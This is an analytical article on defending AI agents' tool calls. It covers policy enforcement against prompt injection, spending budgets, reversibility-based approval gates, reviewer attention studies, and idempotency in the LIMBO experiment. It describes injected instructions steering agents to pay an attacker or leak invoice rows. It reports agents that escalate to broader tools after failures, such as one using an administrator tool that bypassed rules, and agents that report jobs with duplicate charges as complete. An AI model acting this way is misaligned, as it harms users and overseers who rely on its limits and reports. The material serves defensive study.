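If this is true, the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, and Progent adopts it automatically. If it is false, the change needs approval. The operator can leave that decision to a person, or set Progent to refuse or accept every such change. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

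### ToolFence's two phases

ToolFence also uses a model to write the rules, but it ties each argument to the place its value must come from. In the first phase, an isolated model receives the authenticated request, which is what the signed-in user asked for, and tool definitions that the operator controls. It receives no emails, web pages or outside tool descriptions. It produces a list of "capabilities", each of which permits one tool, usually for a set number of uses, and gives each argument one of three labels:

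- Sensitive: the value must come from the user's request or from a record the operator trusts.
- Derived: the value must come from the output of a named tool in the same session.
- Free: the agent may choose the value.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill. The amount is sensitive, the recipient is derived from the bill, and the capability covers one payment.

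In the second phase, ordinary code checks every call. It looks for a capability that covers the tool, compares each value with its permitted source, and confirms that at least one use remains. It also tracks the stage of the task, so that a step can't run before the steps it depends on. If text in an unrelated message leads the agent to propose paying Mallory, ToolFence blocks the payment because the name doesn't match the bill. After the agent pays BillPay, ToolFence also blocks a second payment.

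The first plan may leave out a legitimate step, such as searching a drive before attaching a file. When a call has no matching capability, ToolFence can ask another isolated model whether the user's request requires it. If that model approves, the agent has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as usual.

Checking where a value came from doesn't establish that the source is trustworthy. If an attacker can edit the bill, Mallory's account number will pass the check.

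### What the tests found

Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o from August 2024, so their main results predate 2025 models. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as much ordinary work as they did without Progent. The researchers set Progent to accept every request for a wider policy, to imitate a careless user.

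Without any updates, the initial policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before the agent read anything. In a smaller set of tests with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. With newer models, such a system may have fewer attacks to prevent, at least on a benchmark this well known.

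Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models from 2024 and 2025. These are the results for Qwen3-max, without ToolFence and then with it:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
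| AgentLAB | Several records in a long task | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The defense was weaker on AgentLAB, where 38.3% of attacks still succeeded with Llama 3.3 70B. These attacks spread their instructions over several records so that the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the job. The reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad.

Much of the benefit came from checking arguments. When Li and colleagues switched off those checks on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

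ToolFence also increased the average time from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max. CaMeL, an earlier system that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task, took 81.7 seconds. CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack, but the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues do not report Progent's delay, although each update can require two extra model calls.

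### When agents choose more power than they need

These systems would matter less if agents reliably chose the narrowest tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents do. The researchers wrote 544 scenarios, each with a user's request and six simulated tools. Three tools had limited permissions and three had broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. The researchers recorded how often an agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

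Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents used broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. Every narrow tool returned a temporary error on its first call and worked on its second, while the broad tools worked immediately. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. In another example, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a course. The adviser's enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the agent used an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual rules.

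The test may be somewhat harsh because the researchers kept the tool descriptions neutral, so a model had to work out for itself which tools were more powerful. A real catalogue might mark them. Still, the pattern resembles what happened at PocketOS, where the agent met a credential problem and then used a token with much broader permissions.

Yang and colleagues then tried to change the behaviour by telling models to prefer narrow tools and to retry at the same level before moving up. This helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training models to refuse harmful tasks didn't reliably help. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of harmful requests, up from 21.6%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

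Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers gave models worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for finishing with narrow tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its general test scores changed little. But the training used the same pattern as the test, one temporary failure followed by success, so the improvement may be smaller where tools fail in other ways.

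Even after that training, Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily broad tool in about a quarter of scenarios. An operator should therefore avoid offering a broad tool alongside a narrow one that can do the same job. This also affects what an enforcement point should return when it blocks a call. Progent's default message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. That lets the agent finish legitimate work, but it could also lead the agent to look for a broader tool or split a forbidden $150 payment into two of $75.

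### From one call to a total

A rule that caps each payment at $100 allows a payment of $99. It also allows 200 of them:

200 × $99 = $19,800.

Each of those calls follows the rule. Progent's conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so they cannot express a limit on a total, such as "no more than $300 this month". ToolContract's checker doesn't keep a count either.

ToolFence does count uses. In a test with 285 unauthorised calls, its other checks let 118 through, and adding a limit on uses reduced that to 5. Li and colleagues had deliberately added repeated calls to the test, so the figures don't measure how common such repeats are. The limit is on uses, not dollars, and it applies to each task separately, so someone who makes 200 separate requests gets 200 allowances.

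A rate limit restricts how many calls can happen in a given time. The simplest version counts calls per clock hour, but this has a flaw. With a limit of 20 an hour, an agent can make 20 calls at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. A common alternative gives each customer a store of permits that refills steadily. Each call uses one permit, and a call that finds none left has to wait. If the store holds b permits and gains r an hour, the most calls that can run in t hours is

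b + r × t.

With five permits and two more each hour, an agent could make 53 calls in a day, which would still cost $5,247 at $99 each. Rate limits slow an agent that is stuck in a loop, which gives someone time to notice, but they don't cap spending at a sensible amount.

To limit total refunds, the shop needs a dollar budget for a set period. Suppose it allows each customer $300 in refunds every 30 days, and its agents $2,000 a day across all customers. If one customer tries to get 200 refunds of $99, only three go through, totaling $297. If an attacker spreads the refunds over 200 accounts, the customer budgets don't stop them, but the daily budget stops the agents after 20 refunds, at $1,980.

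The budgets should be tied to something an attacker can't easily create more of. Opening new chats takes almost no effort and opening new accounts takes only a little, but new paid orders are harder to create. So the shop should also limit total refunds on an order to what the customer paid for it. It should keep a single count across every route that can issue a refund, including the website and the staff's software.

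An attacker who uses up a shared budget can stop honest customers from getting refunds for the rest of the day. The shop could send further requests to staff instead of refusing them.

Limits on totals are useful for more than money. ToolFence doesn't count calls that only read data, which is reasonable for speed but would let an agent read thousands of customer records one at a time. A cap on the number of records read per session would prevent this.

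### Reserving the budget before the call

Several agents working at once can overspend a budget even when each one checks it. Suppose a customer has received $200 of the $300 in refunds she is allowed, and two sub-agents each try to refund her another $80. Both read the total before either refund is recorded, find $100 left and issue the refund, so she receives $360 in total.

Taking the smallest limit along the chain of delegation, as Tallam proposes, doesn't cap total spending. If a main agent with a $100 limit starts five sub-agents, each can also have a $100 limit, so together they can spend $500. Similarly, Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that agents' permissions can look harmless individually but be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can't read sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access to it.

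The remedy, as with two refunds on the same order, is to check and record in a single step, here by reserving the money. In SQL, the reservation for one refund could be:

```sql
UPDATE refund_budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 80
WHERE customer_id = :session_customer
  AND spent + reserved + 80 <= 300;
```

The database lets only one update change the row at a time. The first sub-agent's update passes because 200 + 0 + 80 = 280, which is within the limit. The second update's total includes the 80 that the first reserved, so it comes to 200 + 80 + 80 = 360. That is over the limit, so the second update changes nothing. The refund function pays only if its update changed a row.

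ToolFence handles its count of uses in the same way. It reserves a use before the call runs, then counts it if the call succeeds or returns it if the call definitely didn't run. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until someone establishes what happened. Releasing it automatically after ten minutes would be more convenient, but if the payment had gone through, the agent could use the same allowance twice.

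### Who writes the rules, and what if they are wrong

People still have to write some of the policy. Progent supports fixed rules from the organisation, the developer and the user, in that order of priority. A rule that a model writes for one task can't override them. The fixed rules can be short because they cover what should hold for every task.

Someone also has to decide which tools and arguments are dangerous. ToolFence uses a model to label the tools, and if the model labelled the recipient of a payment "free", the later check would accept any recipient. Iyer and Babu had two people label their tools independently. The two people disagreed about some tools, including whether creating a draft email was low or medium risk, and the researchers used the higher label each time. Iyer and Babu warn that their system cannot prevent harm from a wrong label. A company with 20 tools could have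 a person check every label, though it would have to repeat the work when a tool changes.

Rules that are too strict can block legitimate work. In tests without attacks, ToolFence reduced the share of completed tasks by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points with Qwen3-max and by 1.0 to 2.3 with Llama 3.3 70B. In a separate test of 227 legitimate calls, it refused none. When ToolFence could not add missing permissions, the share of tasks completed under attack on ASB fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. The tasks in these benchmarks are fairly clear, and a vague customer request such as "please sort this out" would probably cause more wrong refusals.

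A policy can also be too loose from the start. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy is no wider than the last one, but it can't determine whether the initial policy was right. If that policy allowed payments to anyone, a later one could be narrower and still allow payments to Mallory.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further worries about Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and updates may loosen the rules after the agent reads hostile content. The second criticism seems to concern a version without the solver. In the version Shi and colleagues now describe, a looser policy needs approval, so the main danger is that someone approves it. No AgentDojo attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every request for a wider one, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong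 security awareness.

Both systems also assume that the user is honest. Li and colleagues found that all five unauthorised calls that got past ToolFence's full set of checks came from one task, in which the user's own request presented the attacker's account as a new landlord's. This gap is serious for the shop because the person making the request would also receive the money. If a customer asks for $4,000, a policy based on her words could permit that full amount.

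The shop therefore has to set refund limits itself. Some, such as a maximum amount, can be written as fixed Progent rules. Others depend on records that aren't in the call, such as what the customer paid, so they belong in the refund function. The daily budget also helps when one of these rules is wrong. If a developer sets the cap on each refund to $1,000 instead of $100, the agents can still pay out no more than $2,000 that day.

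## Which calls need a person's approval: reversibility classes

A daily budget limits what the shop's agents can lose, but it doesn't separate a deserved refund from a mistaken one, so the shop will want a person to review some calls before they run. Reviewing every call would take up much of the staff's day, and experiments from 2026 suggest that people approve many bad requests anyway. One way to choose which calls need approval is by how hard a mistake would be to undo.

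Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes on this basis.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Looking up a train time | Run the call |
| R1, restorable | Putting back exactly what was there | Rewording a private note after saving the old text | Run it, then tell the user |
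| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room that the guest can cancel for $10 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Cancelling a colleague's building pass | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Emailing a salary list to a client | Never run without explicit permission |

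Telling the user after an R1 call is enough because the user can still reverse the change. After an R4 call, it is too late to reverse the change, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for approval at that point as notification, not control.

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The class can also depend on the call's arguments. For example, previewing a file edit is R0, but making the edit is not. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering the class of a database query because it begins with `SELECT`, since such a query can still call functions that change data.

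### When an undo restores what was there

For a call to count as restorable, three things must be true:

1. A version history or a copy made before the call holds the earlier state in full.
2. The principal can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An audit log may meet only the first condition. PocketOS's deletion failed the second because only Railway could restore the data, even though it still existed.

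Under the third condition, deleting a message does not undo a disclosure. Suppose the shop's agent sends customer 4127's home address to another customer, and the shop deletes the message a minute later. The records now look as they did before, but the other customer may have read or copied the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any call meant to deliver content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete that content later.

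They treat incidental notices differently. If moving a meeting automatically emails the guests, the class depends on how recoverable the calendar change is. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance, because a reviewer who counts every notice as a disclosure would put many tools in a higher class.

An undo can also destroy somebody else's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

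In a similar test on a database, the agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. A check that compared only the start and end states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Even the same action on the same computer can belong in different reversibility classes, so the tool's name isn't enough to classify it. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

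### How far the labels can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to label 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, 115 in R4 and the other 88 in the three classes between. All the labels are still drafts.

MCP's annotations leave out reversal. To test how much this matters, the researchers translated each tool's annotations into a reversibility class and compared it with the tool's draft label. For example, a read-only tool became R0, and a tool that changes outside systems became R4. The class differed from the draft label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

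For 61 tools, using the annotations instead of the draft labels would change whether the software asked for approval. Judged against the draft labels, the software would skip a required prompt for 20 tools and add an unnecessary one for 41. No combination of annotations produces R2, the compensable class, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were misclassified. Ten tools with a draft label of irreversible had annotations that put them in R0.

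These comparisons assume that the draft labels are right, which nobody has established. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 tools and left two undecided. His ratings matched the draft for 75 of the other 148 and were higher for 67. For 139 tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposed rating was wrong because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to write its results to a file.

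As the researchers note, the 51% match rate isn't an accuracy rate. The sample also deliberately over-represents the small classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

The disagreement over R1 is more worrying. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools with a draft label of R1 and kept only one in that class. R1 is the only class in which a call can change something without prior approval, so a label that is too low does the most damage there. An organisation should probably not rely on an R1 label until it has changed a test record on its own systems and restored it.

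### What the gate caught, and how often it asked

Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and tau2-bench to find where an approval gate would have stopped each one. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Attackers had injected instructions into 949 of the runs and reached their goal in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could link the attack's success to a particular call in 29 of those 47.

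A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have held the harmful call in 18 of the 29 cases, and the researchers' session guard would have held it in all 29. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call because the address can carry stolen data to an attacker's server.

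The extra 11 all came from this treatment of web pages, and all were in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard's score fell back to 18. The result therefore supports being careful with web addresses more than it supports the five classes as a whole.

The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in the 1,209 runs without an attack, slightly more than the simple rule's 1,895. Although that is only about one call in five, just 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

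### POLAR: scoring reversibility when the call is made

A class set in advance can go out of date during a task. A flight booking, for example, might be free to cancel for a day and expensive after that. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each call when the agent proposes it.

An expert first writes down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool undoes it and what is lost in the process. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches for undo steps that fit the current records. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1, where w is the expert's confidence in the entry:

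| Tier | Kind of undo step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Exact inverse | w |
| T2 | Reversal that works only within a limit | w if the limit still holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Compensation with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | None, because the call uses something up | 0 |
| T5 | None, because the call has an outside effect | 0 |

A sequence's score is the score of its weakest step. If the expert's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, which passes POLAR's cutoff of 0.80. If the sequence also includes a step that scores 0, the whole sequence scores 0.

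In the main tests, POLAR blocked any change that scored below the cutoff. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom jobs, and the average task score improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and job type. On the airline jobs, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Most did worse in retail, where the score for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

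In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are also what customers ask for. Blocking them probably explains much of the loss, and is a good reason to ask a person instead. POLAR has a setting that prompts the user to confirm, but the surviving records were too inconsistent for Kang and colleagues to report its effect.

It's also unclear whether the search for undo steps helped. In a separate test on airline jobs with one small model, the researchers allowed only exact inverses as undo steps. The airline had none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking nearly every change did about as well by task score, which doesn't count the harm that a refusal prevented.

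### Why severity matters as well

Reversibility doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. An email thanking a customer for her photo is R4 because it can't be taken back once she has read it, but sending one unnecessarily does almost no harm. Cancelling a delivery of medicine might be R2 if the pharmacy can rebook it for a small fee, yet the patient could go two days without the medicine. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their classes don't replace a judgement of severity.

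A refund is R3 on a plain reading, because getting the money back depends on the customer. Under the suggested policy, a person would have to approve every refund, even one of $5. If a shop also considers severity, it can let small refunds run within fixed budgets and hold large ones for approval.

| | Little harm if wrong | Serious harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo (R1 or R2) | Run the call | Run it within tight limits, or ask if the harm comes before the undo |
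| Hard to undo (R3 or R4) | Run it within fixed limits and check a sample later | Ask a person, or don't give the agent the tool |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that an organisation decide explicitly what oversight to apply to each of the following: payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outside messages. The oversight can differ between them.

### How often people notice a bad request

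Holding calls for approval helps only if the reviewer refuses the bad ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate isn't alarming by itself.

The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

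These testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may well do better. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to let an automated check replace most prompts, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This suggests that asking for approval once for a whole plan may be more useful than asking thirty times for single commands, though the rejection rate could also just reflect that plans contain more to dislike.

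The contents of the approval prompt also matter. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

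They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed the requests in one of four ways.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
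| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The benefit of adding information is fairly clear. The last improvement, from rearranging that information, could be chance, since each group had only 20 people. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they saw far more such requests than any real reviewer would.

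Suppose the session guard held all 29 attacks from the replay for review. If reviewers approved 55% of them, 16 would still go ahead. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study, 25 would. These estimates are rough because the figures come from very different experiments, but they show that many attacks could go ahead even if the guard held every one.

Showing people fewer approval prompts may not stop them from approving actions they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. A second group saw only the actions a model flagged for review. The model flagged all seven, and this group approved 46%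 of those seven.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with about 18 for the first group, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

The most cautious people in that group had chosen "never" and so didn't see some of the prompts, which pushes the 67% up. But 60% of all unrequested actions still went ahead. Perhaps people who have asked for a prompt treat it as a formality. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, since everyone in that group who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why 74% of those asked let it read private messages, compared with 35% in the first group.

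Survey responses and incident reports suggest that users often approve agents' actions without careful review. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 48% said they read permission requests carefully. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of file problems involving agents. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show `python3 setup.py` with no description of what the script would do.

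People who approve fewer of an agent's actions may still supervise it in other ways. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a coding task that someone is watching, but it can't undo a payment that has already gone through.

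### What a sound approval contains

Suppose customer 4127's $180 lamp arrives broken, and the agent may refund only $100 without asking. The enforcement point holds the call, and a member of staff approves it. The stored approval might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "640917", "amount": 180,
    "reason": "damaged", "photo_id": "p-311"
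  },
  "effect": "Pays $180 to the customer. The shop cannot take it back.",
  "requested_by": "support-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "customer-4127",
  "approved_by": "staff-12",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-01T15:30:00Z",
  "uses_left": 1
}
```

Ordinary code should use the actual call to write the description that the reviewer sees. If the model wrote it, an injected instruction could make the model describe a $180 payment as $18. The reviewer needs the exact arguments, the expected effect and any relevant history, such as an earlier refund on the order. Salerno and colleagues also recommend making it clearer whether the user can reverse an action.

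The approval covers only this call. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the arguments that the reviewer saw and check again if the arguments change, because otherwise the action that runs can differ from the one a person accepted. If the agent raises the amount to $185, it needs a new approval. It should also need one if a developer updates the refund tool before the call runs. The function must still check the order when the call runs, and it should mark the approval as used in the same step that reserves the budget.

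An approval should expire because the facts it was based on can change. The customer may accept a replacement lamp an hour later, and an agent acting on a forgotten approval would then pay her as well. The time limit might be half an hour for a live chat and a day for a back-office queue. If nobody answers in time, the call should not run.

No agent should be able to approve its own request, and neither should its sub-agents or any program that can use its credentials or read the reviewer's messages. The customer can confirm which item she means, but she can't approve her own refund. If an employee told the agent to issue the refund, a second employee should approve it. A business with one owner and no staff can't separate these roles, but its approvals still guard against the agent's mistakes, though not the owner's.

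Designers also need to decide how much a refusal blocks. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If a person refuses the $180 refund for the lamp, the system should block every further refund on that order until a person lifts the block. Otherwise, the agent could split the amount into two refunds of $90.

The shop can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject requests, and planting deliberately wrong requests that the software blocks even if a reviewer approves them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that missed errors should trigger a break, a change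 of reviewer or more training.

A reviewer who approved 11 of 20 planted refunds would match the 55% rate among Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who saw only a short description. The shop would then have reason to improve the prompt before blaming the reviewer.

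## Calls that fail without a clear answer: the LIMBO experiment

A person can approve a payment and still not know whether it happened. Suppose customer 4127 agrees to pay $60 for a spare part, and the shop's agent calls `charge_customer`. After 30 seconds the call times out, which means the host stops waiting for a reply. The request may have got lost on its way to the payment company, in which case the customer has paid nothing. The company may have taken the $60, but its reply got lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through a minute later.

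The host gets the same timeout in all three cases. If the agent sends the charge again, that fixes the first case, but the customer pays $120 in the other two. If the agent gives up, the customer isn't charged twice, but the shop never gets paid in the first case.

### What LIMBO tested

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, September 2026) introduced LIMBO, a simulated workplace built to study calls that fail without a clear answer. It has six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software releases. An agent gets a routine job, such as charging three customers and emailing the finance team, and LIMBO makes one chosen call go wrong in one of twelve ways. A ledger records every effect that actually occurred, and software grades the run against it. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

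Each job ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Agents could look up most records, wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator for help. At the end they filed a report, with space to list anything they were unsure about. Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly in a minimal host. Some also ran in three ready-made hosts, or production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI). There were 25,930 runs in total.

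These are the duplicate rates for the faults that matter most here. They leave out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| What really happened | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The call took effect, but the server reported an internal error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
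| The call was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the call twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well in the first row because they nearly always looked up the record before trying again. The second row has the same hidden outcome and remedy, and only the error is different. Yet both groups made many more duplicates there, presumably because "internal error" sounds more like a failure than "timeout" does.

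In the last row, the models had no error to react to. All eight scored 74% or 75%, so the figure mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's calls had no protection against repeats. A company whose payment provider filters out repeated requests would see a much lower figure.

The host made little difference, with duplicate rates across the same models between 26% and 30% in all four hosts. But when Li added automatic retries, which many client libraries perform without reporting them to the model, the share of faulty runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

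Agents rarely noticed the duplicates they had made. In the main experiment, the agent reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so the shop would probably learn about the second $60 from the customer.

### Why checking first is not enough

The third row of the table is the hard one, because looking before retrying is what a careful person would do. This is what happens to the $60 charge if the agent checks first:

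| Seconds | If the request got lost | If the request is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent sends the charge | The agent sends the charge |
| 30 | The call times out | The call times out |
| 35 | A lookup shows no charge | A lookup shows no charge |
| 40 | The agent sends it again, and the customer pays $60 | The agent sends it again, and the customer pays $60 |
| 90 | Nothing more happens | The first request goes through, and she has paid $120 |

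At 40 seconds the agent has exactly the same information in both columns, so no amount of care could lead it to act differently. Li turns this into a proof:

1. Take an agent that acts only on what it can observe and always finishes the job when the request got lost. To finish, it has to send the charge again at some point, say within T seconds of the timeout.
2. Now suppose the request is only delayed, and will take effect more than T seconds after the timeout.
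3. Until then, every lookup gives the same answer as if the request had got lost, so the agent again sends the charge within T seconds.
4. The new charge goes through, the delayed one follows, and the customer pays twice.

An agent that waits longer has a larger T, but a longer delay causes the same failure. An agent can avoid this failure by giving up or asking a person, but then it no longer finishes every job by itself.

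The proof doesn't apply if the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose the service guarantees that a request takes effect within 90 seconds or never, and that new records appear in lookups within 120 seconds. An agent that checks 90 + 120 = 210 seconds after sending the request can trust an empty result. If it instead times out at 30 seconds, waits another 120 and checks at 150, it can't rule out that the request succeeded, because a request that took effect at 90 seconds might not appear until 210.

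In 123 of LIMBO's runs with a delayed call, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the call again, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the documented lookup lag, but mistakenly counted it from the error.

Li also tested having the host enforce a wait before checking. When every delay was 90 seconds, a host that waited 120 seconds got 99% of runs exactly right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a host that waited an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

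Frontier models were safer without a lookup than with an up-to-date one, duplicating 13% of writes rather than 28%. Without a lookup they asked the operator in 87% of cases, whereas with one they relied on the empty result.

That operator had an advantage over real staff because he could see what had actually happened in every failed call and answered after 15 minutes, long after a 90-second delay had ended. A shop employee who opens the payment dashboard 35 seconds in sees the same empty list as the agent and can make the same mistake.

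### Why a reused key is enough

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the request takes effect only once, even if it is repeated. Suppose the host attaches the key `order-718203-part` to the $60 charge. The call times out as before, and at 40 seconds the host sends it again with the same key. The payment company has no result under that key, so it charges $60 and saves the result. At 90 seconds the first request arrives. The company finds the key and returns the saved result without charging again.

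The host can therefore repeat the call until it gets an answer, without knowing which of the three cases applies. Repeating the call gets at least one request through, and at most one takes effect because they all carry the same key. The key also prevents a second effect when the network delivers the same request twice, provided the host included it in the first request.

In LIMBO's ordinary set-up, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. When Li let every write that needed a key accept one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with faults, without being told to. In the tests with delays of up to two hours, a host that also attached keys itself got 94% of runs exactly right, taking an average of 1.5 simulated minutes.

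The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In the 432 cases where the agent repeated a delayed call with its original key, there were no duplicates. But in 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both ended in duplicates.

A key also does nothing unless the server checks it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on calls that took effect but whose replies were lost. Simple retries produced duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every call that changed something reduced this only to 45%, because three of the twelve services checked the keys. Those three had no duplicates. MCP's `idempotentHint` is no substitute, since it only labels a tool as safe to repeat.

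Most payment companies support keys. Adyen's *API idempotency* says customers can safely resend a payment call that timed out. But Checkout.com deletes keys after 24 hours by default, according to the February 2025 version of its *Idempotency* page. If an agent resumes a stalled job two days later, the old key no longer prevents a second charge.

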